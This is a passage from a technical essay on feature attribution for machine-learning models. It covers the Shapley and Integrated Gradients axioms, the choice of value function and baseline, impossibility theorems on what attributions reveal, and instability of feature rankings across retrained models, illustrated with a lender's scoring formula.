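Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients can violate this, as in the example of the lender who awards no further points for income above 40 thousand. Sundararajan and colleagues treated sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. That is true of Integrated Gradients, which gives zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that it isn't true of attribution methods in general, since a method could satisfy completeness by assigning the whole difference in output to a feature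 that didn't change.

The dummy axiom, which some papers also call sensitivity, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. Symmetry requires two features to get the same score if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs, so a bank that averages two scoring models can average their attributions.

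Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT and LRP fail this requirement because they pass finite differences or shares back through the layers. The chain rule makes ordinary gradients independent of how the function is split into layers, but it does not hold for finite differences. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example using Deep SHAP, a layer-by-layer approximation of Shapley values. For the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with every input at 1 and every baseline at 0, the scores are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first.

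### What singles out Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a payoff among players satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. Sarpong and Commey sketch the argument. Let $u_T$ be the game whose payoff is 1 if every member of the group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives nothing to players outside $T$, and symmetry and completeness split the 1 equally among those inside. Every game is a weighted sum of games of this kind, so linearity determines the division for every other game. The guarantor rule, which requires only one of two signatures, is $u_{\{1\}} + u_{\{2\}} - u_{\{1,2\}}$. Each guarantor therefore gets $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

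Without symmetry, the remaining axioms no longer determine a unique method. They also allow a method that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$, this method gives the whole output to the last feature. Sundararajan and Najmi used it as a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's claim that their three axioms made symmetry redundant.

The axioms apply to the value function $v$, not the model, and they leave open how to define $v$ from the model.

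### Which value function?

Suppose a model computes $f = x_1$, and the data contain a second feature, $x_2$, that exactly copies $x_1$. Both have a mean of 0, and both equal 1 for the input being explained. One can fill in an absent feature by drawing it independently of the known features (the interventional version) or from cases that share their values (the conditional or observational version).

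| Known features | $v$, drawn independently | $v$, drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The two versions differ only in the third row, because $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ only when the draw is conditional. Each pair of Shapley values satisfies all four axioms for its own $v$. In the conditional version, the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal scores. The dummy axiom does not apply to $x_2$ there, because knowing $x_2$ changes the expected output. The conditional scores violate the dummy axiom if it is applied to $f$ instead of $v$, because $f$ does not use $x_2$.

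Sundararajan and Najmi think the axioms should apply to $f$, and that the number of possible value functions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". They also computed conditional Shapley values for records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. Their linear model used only three of the features, but the other seven also got non-zero scores. Sparse data made the problem worse. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact values, any one feature identifies the patient, so the first feature in an ordering gets all the credit. Averaging over orderings then gives all ten features the same score, whatever the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the records is enough to cause this. Treating similar values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

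They also claim, less convincingly, that conditional values violate linearity. In their example, nearly all the data have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, and the input being explained, $(5, 5)$, is very rare. They explain $y^2$ with $y$ as the only feature, $x$ with $x$ as the only feature, and $y^2 + x$ with both. The score for $y$ is 22.5 when explaining $y^2$ and 13.25 when explaining $y^2 + x$. But if all three explanations include both features, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25. Linearity holds, and the discrepancy comes from changing the list of features.

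Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that this list is a real difficulty for the conditional version. Suppose signatures are rare, both guarantors have signed, and the lender's database records the second signature in two columns. With one column per guarantor, each gets about 1/2. With the duplicate as a third player, each column gets about 1/3, so the first guarantor's share falls although the lending rule is the same. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of one model that would produce different numbers because only one includes a harmless-looking feature that perfectly tracks a sensitive one. The conditional version also requires, in principle, knowing $2^d$ distributions, which nobody does.

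Kumar and colleagues don't recommend the interventional version either, and call the choice a "catch-22". Computing $v$ with independent draws requires running the model on inputs that may never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = -1$ when the two features are copies. The training data don't determine how a model behaves on such inputs. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ give the same output whenever the features are equal, but their interventional scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). The conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5) for all three. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real people's data but not on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates.

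Part of the dispute is whether a feature can matter indirectly, and Kumar and colleagues describe researchers on both sides. Adler and colleagues wanted a method to flag stand-ins for a sensitive feature, as when a lender uses neighbourhood in place of race, whereas Merrick and Taly found it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model does not use. For the copied feature, at least, Chen and colleagues seem right that the choice should depend on the application. Nobody disputes either column of the table. The attribution (1, 0) describes which input the formula uses, and (0.5, 0.5) describes how much each feature helps someone predict the output. The practical objections remain, because a person who has chosen the right question can still face impossible inputs or distributions that are hard to estimate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still sets out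 both versions.

Causal knowledge adds further options. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) draws the unknown features after setting the known ones by intervention, instead of drawing them from cases that match the known ones. For $f = x_1$, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies because they share a cause, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the scores are (1, 0). If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the scores are (0.5, 0.5). *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives up symmetry and allows only some orderings, for instance those that place causes before effects. With that restriction, the scores are (0, 1) when $x_2$ is the cause.

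### When Integrated Gradients is unique

A path method integrates the gradient along a curve from the baseline to the input, and Integrated Gradients is the path method that uses a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for its uniqueness in two steps. First, relying on a theorem about cost sharing, they claimed that only path methods have completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy property. They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

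Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first step was false as stated. In cost sharing, a larger demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative attributions must be allowed, which also admits paths that double back on themselves. Attribution along such a path satisfies the axioms but can give a negative score to a feature of a function that only increases. To repair the result, they added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages over paths that never double back.

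That large family includes Integrated Gradients, which uses a single diagonal path, and Baseline Shapley, which averages over all the paths that switch one feature at a time. Baseline Shapley is Sundararajan and Najmi's name for Shapley values in which an absent feature takes its baseline value. The second step of the original argument also failed, because Lerma and Lucas found other single paths that preserve symmetry.

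Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved which additional axioms do leave only the straight line.

| Methods under consideration | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never double back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
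| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, smooth models only | A rule for products of powers, continuity |

Affine scale invariance means that changing units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the scores. Under symmetric monotonicity, a feature whose slope is everywhere smaller than another's cannot get a larger score per unit of change. The rule for products of powers divides credit in proportion to the exponents, so for $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a baseline of zero, $x_1$ gets a hundred times the score of $x_2$. Baseline Shapley would give them equal scores.

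Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), the output is 216. Integrated Gradients splits it into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Baseline Shapley splits it into 170 and 46. If the features are dollars that two people put into a joint investment, the proportional split looks fair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom makes more sense at first sight for sharing costs than for explaining models. They expect that other applications will require properties that Integrated Gradients lacks, and doubt that there is a single best method. Sundararajan and colleagues had already called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either Integrated Gradients' or Baseline Shapley's answer for the minimum of two features.

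### The baseline

Even someone who accepts every axiom in one of those rows still has to choose a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, use a model that always outputs the same number $c$ to prove that a baseline is unavoidable. No feature affects the output, so the dummy axiom gives every feature zero, and the scores cannot sum to $c$ unless $c$ is zero. They can only sum to a difference between two outputs.

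Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), where the output is 6. From a baseline of (0, 0), the straight path is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ and the derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other, so

$$\phi_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 3.$$

From (1, 1), the path is $(1 + \alpha, 1 + 2\alpha)$, and

$$\phi_1 = 1\int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha) \, d\alpha = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = 2\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha) \, d\alpha = 3.$$

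The two features tie in the first case, and $x_2$ is ahead in the second. Baseline Shapley gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients from both baselines, so only the choice of baseline affects the scores here. If $f$ is the bill for $x_1$ items at a price of $x_2$ each, another possible comparison is getting the same two items free. The baseline is then (2, 0), and the scores are (0, 6) because only the price changes.

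For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero and that contains no signal. The second condition is needed because a deliberately altered photograph of something else can also score zero for "elephant", and traces of that photograph would then show up in the attribution. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions. With a black baseline, however, a black pixel always gets a score of zero because it does not differ from the baseline, even when it is part of the object, as in a photograph of a blackbird. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies that others have tried, such as averaging the results from a black and a white baseline or using training images as baselines. Each of these remedies satisfies some version of the axioms.

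The freedom to choose a baseline can be useful in a loan decision. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the applicant's own values for anything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get a score of zero, and the attribution is divided among only the features the applicant could change. Someone who wants to know whether the lender penalizes age would need a different baseline, since this one always gives age a score of zero.

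### Building attributions from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the usual axioms restrict the scores too much, and they propose a different starting point. They show that, for a smooth model, any method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property gives the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. With a further continuity condition, they bound the remainder using the model's curvature. They conclude that all such methods behave much like gradient times input and may share its faults. This holds for nearly linear models, but for other models the remainder can be large. For $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), gradient times input gives (6, 6), twice what Integrated Gradients gives from a baseline of zero.

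Of the usual axioms they keep only linearity, and they begin with models so simple that the right attribution might be obvious. These models output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Suppose there are two features between 0 and 1, and the box is $(a, b] \times (c, d]$. Their first suggestion gives feature 1 a score of $d - c$ if $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and zero otherwise. If the box is tall, almost any $x_2$ will do, so being inside depends mostly on $x_1$ and $x_1$ deserves more credit. Feature 2 gets $b - a$ by the same reasoning. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of small boxes, linearity adds up their attributions, and in the limit the sum becomes an integral:

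$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y) \, dy, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 f(x, x_2) \, dx.$$

Each score is the model's average output with one feature held at its actual value. Statisticians already used this quantity and called it partial dependence.

The second formula can give credit to a feature the model ignores. If $f = x_1$, it gives $x_2$ a score of 0.5, the average of $x_1$. Subtracting the overall average output from both scores would fix that, and the framework allows it because the scores for the boxes were only a suggestion. In general, a user chooses a measure $\mu_{j,x}$, a way of weighting the input space, for each feature $j$ and input $x$, and the attribution is $\phi_j = \int f \, d\mu_{j,x}$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau write that doing feature attribution in their framework is "equivalent to choosing a family of measures". One choice yields the conditional expectation given feature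 $j$, and another yields the average when the other features vary independently, so the dispute over value functions becomes a dispute over which measure to choose. Integrated Gradients does not fit the framework, which requires models with nearly equal outputs to get nearly equal scores, because such models can have very different gradients.

They also tried to choose the measure by an outside standard, namely how many of the features a linear model really uses get a high score. The best measures generally differed from model to model.

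### Consistency and correctness

Axioms are more than consistency checks, but satisfying them does not make an attribution score correct. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom with any baseline, yet its scores change with the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed only that their approach rules out artifacts of the attribution method, while artifacts of the data and the network remain. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that completeness and linearity even limit what can be learned about a model from its scores.

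A method can violate an axiom and still be correct, as gradients do when they violate completeness and sensitivity but correctly give slopes. Anyone who requires completeness has already chosen part of the target. Implementation invariance suits questions about the function a network computes, but an engineer who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its output may want scores that depend on its layers. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

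Axioms can also determine the scores, as well as check their consistency. Once the model, the input and the value function are fixed, only one vector of scores satisfies the four Shapley axioms. Each score is an average of marginal contributions, so a Kernel SHAP estimate of it can be too high or too low, and more samples will bring the estimate closer. A fully specified Shapley value therefore has a target property in the same sense as the pollster's average income.

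Even exact Shapley values can misrepresent which features are relevant to a prediction, where a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that they can be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

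Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a home or has no debt, and approves an applicant who has both a home and a debt. The home alone guarantees approval, so the debt is irrelevant in this sense. If all four combinations are equally likely, the approval rate is 3/4 overall and 1/2 among people with debt, and the Shapley values are 3/8 for the home and −1/8 for the debt. The −1/8 is misleading for someone who wants to know what secured this approval, but sensible for someone who wants to know whether debt tends to count against applicants. Both papers show that Shapley values are the wrong measure of relevance as the papers define it, but not that the values are wrong about the average they compute.

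It is harder to show that anyone needs that average. Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. In the lender's model with the extra penalty, the refused applicant's debt has a Shapley value of −1.3. Reducing the debt to the average level would raise the score by 1.6 with two late payments on record or by 1.0 with one, but it would not raise any applicant's score by 1.3.

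## Theorems on what an attribution reveals about a model

People usually use attribution scores to learn what a model would output for other inputs. A refused loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer wants to know whether a model reacts to a feature it should ignore. A score can measure its target property correctly without answering such questions, and several theorems limit how far scores can answer them.

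### Identical scores, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a preprint that the journal PNAS published in 2024, treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score. Let $F_1$ be the set of models for which the answer is yes, and $F_0$ the set for which it is no. The user sees the attribution $\phi(f)$ and follows some rule $h$, where $h(\phi(f))$ is the probability of answering yes. The rule can be as clever as the user likes, but the scores are all it has to go on. Two numbers measure how good it is:

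$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \big[ 1 - h(\phi(f)) \big].$$

Sensitivity is the chance of a correct yes for whichever model in $F_1$ the rule handles worst, and specificity is the chance of a correct no for whichever model in $F_0$ it handles worst. A user who ignores the scores and answers yes 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any guess of this kind gives a total of 1, while a perfect rule would give 2. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the attribution method has completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, every rule satisfies

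$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

In the worst case, then, a user who reads the scores does no better than one who guesses.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't constrain its behaviour further away, a condition neural networks easily meet. Second, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the question is about.

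The proof constructs two models that differ near the input but have the same attribution. Additive models are enough for this. If $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give feature $j$ the score $f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$, where $X$ follows the baseline distribution. The score depends only on the value of $f_j$ at the input and its average over the baseline, so with a single baseline point it depends on $f_j$ at only two places.

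Take the lender's original formula, with the average applicant as baseline, and call it Lender A. Lender B treats debt and late payments in the same way but awards different points for income:

| Income (thousands) | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from Lender A | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Points from Lender B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Straight lines connect the points. The refused applicant earns 50 thousand and the average applicant earns 60 thousand, so both lenders give the refused applicant a total of −1.0 and attributions of −0.4 for income, −1.0 for debt and −0.5 for late payments. If the refused applicant earned another 5 thousand, the total would rise to −0.8 at Lender A and fall to −1.2 at Lender B.

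Suppose a rule answers yes with probability $q$ given these scores. It must do so for both lenders. Lender A belongs to $F_1$, so the rule's sensitivity is at most $q$. Lender B belongs to $F_0$, so the rule's specificity is at most $1 - q$, and the sum of sensitivity and specificity is at most 1. The same argument applies to other scores, because for any behaviour near the input, one can choose the model's values elsewhere so that the baseline average produces whatever score is needed. A very large positive score is therefore no safer to interpret than a small one.

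The same construction prevents an attribution score from revealing whether a model uses a spurious feature. If a lender awards 2.4 points at incomes of both 50 and 60, income gets an attribution score of zero, whether the points are the same at every income or drop steeply on either side of 50.

Plain gradients lack completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they do better in this example. The gradient for income is 0.04 at Lender A and −0.04 at Lender B. In a smooth model, the sign of a non-zero gradient shows, by definition, whether a small enough increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. The sign may be wrong for larger increases, because a third lender's model could have the same slope as Lender A's at 50 and turn downwards at 51.

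The same attribution also reveals more to a user who already knows that the model is simple. For a linear model, the remainder in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's formula is zero, which leaves only the gradient times the change from the baseline. A user who knows that the lender's formula is linear can therefore divide the income score of −0.4 by the income difference of −10 to get the slope, 0.04, which rules out Lender B.

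### What an explanation can rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make that prior knowledge part of the definition. The user knows that the model $f$ belongs to some class $F$, such as linear functions or decision trees. Once the user sees the output at $x_0$, the remaining candidates are

$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{ g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0) \}.$$

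After the explanation arrives, the candidates are the smaller set $F_{\text{explain}}$, whose members also have the same explanation at $x_0$. Now draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other inputs, and write $F|_S$ for all the combinations of outputs that models in $F$ can produce on it. The explanation is informative if

$$\Pr_S \big( F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S \big) > 0,$$

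which means that the explanation has some chance of excluding a pattern of predictions that the output alone left open. An explanation can shrink the set of candidates without doing this. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A reported gradient of zero excludes the trees that jump exactly at $x_0$, but the remaining trees can produce every pattern of predictions on the sample that was possible before.

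Linear functions illustrate the definition. If a user knows that the points for income follow a straight line and equal 2.0 at an income of 50 (in thousands of dollars), a gradient of 0.04 determines the whole line. Suppose instead that the user knows only that the points follow a smooth curve within 0.001 of some straight line. The curve and the line make practically the same predictions, but a wiggle within a few dozen dollars of 50 thousand can change the gradient there from 0.04 to −0.04 without moving the curve by more than 0.001. The wiggle can be narrow enough to miss every income in any finite sample, so the gradient rules out no pattern of predictions. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative for linear functions but "fully uninformative" for slightly noisy ones, meaning uninformative for every function in the class, at almost every input and for samples of any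 size.

They found the same divide for other explanations and classes of model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable, even with a limit on how steep it is | Differentiable, with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| Gradient | A polynomial | A polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
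| SHAP, interventional version | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Some input with a different decision | A decision tree of any depth, or a continuous function | A decision tree of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different decision | No case among these classes | A decision tree of any depth, or a continuous function |

The limit on how fast the slope changes does a lot of work. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, then

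$$\big| f(x_0 + t) - f(x_0) - t f'(x_0) \big| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \beta t^2.$$

Suppose a lender publishes a gradient of 0.04 for income, together with a guarantee that this slope changes by no more than 0.004 for each thousand of income. An applicant can conclude that another 5 thousand would add between 0.15 and 0.25 points. For another 20 thousand, the guaranteed range runs from 0 to 1.6, and beyond that even the direction of the change is uncertain. Günther and colleagues recommend supplying this kind of additional information with an explanation.

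SHAP depends on more of the input space than a gradient does, so its failure on deep trees is less obvious. Interventional SHAP holds some features at the applicant's values, so apart from the model's overall average, its scores depend only on the model's outputs at inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost surely contains no such inputs. A tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny leaf around each sampled input and output anything there, without changing its outputs at the inputs that determine the scores. It can also compensate elsewhere for any change in the overall average, so the scores don't rule out any pattern of predictions on the sample.

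Correct scores don't prevent this. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, like the two lenders' formulas, interventional SHAP has about as clear a target as any attribution can have. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is still fully uninformative for such sums when each term can be a tree of any depth. An applicant who learns exactly how many points an income of 50 thousand earned, relative to the average, has learned nothing certain about an income of 51 thousand. Collecting explanations for any finite number of applicants doesn't help either.

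A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. Once the applicant and the sampled inputs have used up all the leaves, the tree can no longer be adjusted to match arbitrary SHAP values, so the explanation excludes something. This positive result is weaker than it sounds because the proof relies on samples that exhaust the leaves. A boosted model that adds up 100 trees of depth six is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 600, so the theorem counts SHAP as informative for it, but a tree that deep can have $2^{600}$ leaves. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

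Counterfactuals do well in the table only when they meet their stated objective of finding the nearest approved application. If that application has 10 thousand less debt, the applicant learns that the model refuses every application closer than that. An approved application that is merely nearby shows the applicant the outcome for only that one application. Günther and colleagues note that practical software uses search heuristics, which don't guarantee finding the nearest one.

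### Worst cases and trained models

Lender B and a tree with a tiny leaf around every sampled applicant are both strange models. One can reasonably object that training rarely produces such models, and that theorems about them have little bearing on the models people use.

The objection has less force against Günther and colleagues than it may seem. Their negative results concern what the user can exclude, so they hold for every model in the class, even a straight line. A simple model doesn't help a user who doesn't know it is simple. But Günther and colleagues apply a very strict standard. They ask what an explanation excludes with certainty, and a pollster's sample wouldn't pass that test either. A user who thinks the model's output is unlikely to fluctuate wildly can reasonably learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to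 future research, and they accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code. Certainty matters more to someone who has to contest a decision, or to a regulator dealing with a company that may have chosen its model to produce harmless explanations.

Bilodeau and colleagues' bound is a worst case in a stronger sense, since sensitivity and specificity each depend on the single least favourable model. They also analysed an average case. The model has one feature,

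$$f(x) = a x^2 - x,$$

the input is $x = 1$, and $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The slope at the input is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a > 0.5$. With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution:

$$\phi = f(1) - E[f(X)] = a \big( 1 - E[X^2] \big) - \big( 1 - E[X] \big).$$

If the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, its mean is 0 and its mean square is 0.64, so $\phi = 0.36a - 1$, which is positive only when $a > 2.78$. For any $a$ between 0.5 and 2.78, the attribution is negative although the output rises with $x$. For example, when $a = 1$, the slope is 1 and the attribution is −0.64. A standard normal variable falls between 0.5 and 2.78 about 31 per cent of the time.

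If the baseline is instead fixed at 0.8, the mean square is still 0.64 but the mean is 0.8, so $\phi = 0.36a - 0.2$. This is positive when $a > 0.56$, and the signs disagree only about 2 per cent of the time. The proposition in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* covers both baselines, because for this family it requires only that the mean square lie between ½ and 1. But its proof uses the unstated assumption that the mean is zero. With that assumption added, the rate of disagreement is between 29 and 31 per cent for every baseline the proposition allows. Without it, the rate can be close to zero, because comparing $f(1)$ with the output at a point just below 1 is almost the same as measuring the slope.

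The example still shows that attributions can often have the opposite sign from the slope, even in a family of ordinary curves. This result depends heavily on the baseline and on how people read the score. Someone who knew that the model belonged to this family could use the size of the attribution to calculate $a$, and from it the exact slope. The error comes only from reading a negative score to mean that increasing the feature would lower the output.

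Bilodeau and colleagues ran a more direct test on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, examined attributions for 20 test inputs, and compared what a user would infer from the scores with how the networks behaved. Inferences from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often about as good as guesses, and plain gradients did better in some of the comparisons. Twenty inputs is a small sample, but the networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the poor results can't be explained by models designed to produce misleading attributions.

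Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead to state the question precisely and then query the model repeatedly. A single query with an income of 55 distinguishes Lender A from Lender B. Two queries are also enough to estimate the slope of the slightly noisy line, where the gradient fails. If the curve stays within 0.001 of a straight line, the difference between its values at 45 and 55, divided by 10, gives the slope of the line to within 0.0002.

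For recourse, the user can try random changes that the applicant could realistically make. If a tenth of those changes would lead to approval, 30 random queries miss all of them with a probability of $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 per cent. LIME's timing test used far more samples, 5,000. More queries are needed when successful changes are rare or involve many features at once, since trying ten values for each of $d$ features takes $10^d$ runs. Queries also require access to the model, so an applicant who receives only a letter with scores has to rely on the kind of inference that the theorems are about.

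### Rankings that hold for every good model

So far the model has been fixed. But lenders retrain their models, and equally accurate models can divide their reliance on correlated features differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a single ranking of features can be right for all of them. They rank features by global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. The ranking should agree with each model's own scores, be the same for every model, and be total, meaning that it decides every pair of features. They call this last property "complete", but it is unrelated to the completeness property that requires scores to add up. They also wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness in the adding-up sense cannot coexist with linearity, although Shapley values have both properties.

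A ranking agrees with a model if it never places one feature above another that the model scores higher. If one good model scores income above the debt-to-income ratio and an equally good model does the opposite, no total ranking can agree with both. A total ranking has to put one of the two features first, and either choice contradicts one of the models. This is the whole proof, which Caraker and colleagues also checked in the proof assistant Lean.

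A ranking that allows ties avoids this conflict, because it can tie the two features and so reverse neither model's order. This works only if agreement means not reversing a model's order. Caraker and colleagues' written definition is stricter and requires the ranking to place one feature above another whenever the model does. A tie would violate that definition, so no ranking, total or not, could agree with both models. Their later results treat ties as faithful, which makes sense only under the weaker definition.

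The theorem assumes that models with opposite rankings exist. Caraker and colleagues show that such models must exist if swapping two features' columns leaves the data distribution unchanged. For example, swapping the inputs of the model $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$ gives $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$, which has the same expected error and the opposite ranking. The argument works for any class of models that contains the swapped version of each of its models.

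Ordinary training can produce such pairs by chance. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree splits on $x_1$, it uses up much of the signal that $x_1$ shares with $x_2$, so later trees gain less from splitting on $x_2$. A different random seed may favour $x_2$ instead. Under idealized assumptions, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the favoured feature gets $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. For a correlation of 0.9, that is 5.3 times the importance. In their experiments, the trees split on the favoured feature between 1.3 and 2.5 times as often as on the other, depending on tree depth, so the formula greatly exaggerates the imbalance. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

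Real features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income in Caraker and colleagues' example, are rarely exact substitutes. They therefore used simulated data to vary how much two correlated features differed in their true effects, and measured the flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that rank the two in opposite orders. When the effects were equal, the rate was about 50 per cent, as the symmetry argument predicts. At a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 0.2 between effects averaging 1 was enough to reduce it to zero. At a correlation of 0.99, the rate was still 48 per cent when the effects differed by 1.0. The exact thresholds are doubtful, because for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 one of their tables gives 48 per cent and another gives zero. They also found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

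*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a related effect after comparing the attributions of tree-based, linear and neural models that made equivalent predictions. When trained on the same split of the data, models of the same type ranked features identically (correlation 1.000), while the rate of disagreement between types was 61.9 per cent. The shared split was meant to remove the training randomness behind Caraker and colleagues' flips, so the remaining disagreement comes from the type of model. A lender who picks a tree-based model over a linear one for its accuracy may also change the reasons applicants receive.

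These findings answer the worst-case objection for rankings across models, but not for inferences about a single model. In Bilodeau and colleagues' construction, different models share one attribution, so the user cannot tell them apart. In these findings, the models have different attributions, each of which may be correct for its own model.

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models. For two features with interchangeable roles, the expected averages are equal, and the honest result is a tie. An average over a finite number of models will almost never come out exactly equal, so someone still has to decide which gaps are too small to count. If the true gap between two features is $\Delta$ and the standard deviation of the gap from one model to the next is $\sigma$, putting them in the right order 95 per cent of the time takes about

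$$M = 2.71 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, $\Delta$ was about 0.15 times $\sigma$, which implies about 120 models. As the gap approaches zero, the number grows without limit.

In a simulation with 40 pairs of correlated features, rankings from single models flipped 16 to 19 per cent of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3 to 4 per cent. The averages still ranked all 40 pairs, so the improvement came from less noise, not from ties. A method that left features unranked when their confidence intervals overlapped had flip rates of 0.2 to 3.1 per cent, but it ranked only about 22 of the pairs.

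Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender that must state its main reasons for refusing an applicant. With one random seed the main reason is "insufficient income", and with another it is an excessive ratio of debt to income. They suggest averaging attributions over retrained models and naming both reasons, which would at least keep the refusal letter the same from one retraining to the next. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas one particular model refused the applicant. If that model relies almost entirely on income, the joint statement misdescribes its decision. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability. The same combination would suit the applicant better than the joint statement.

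## Features that a model uses but that are unrelated to the outcome

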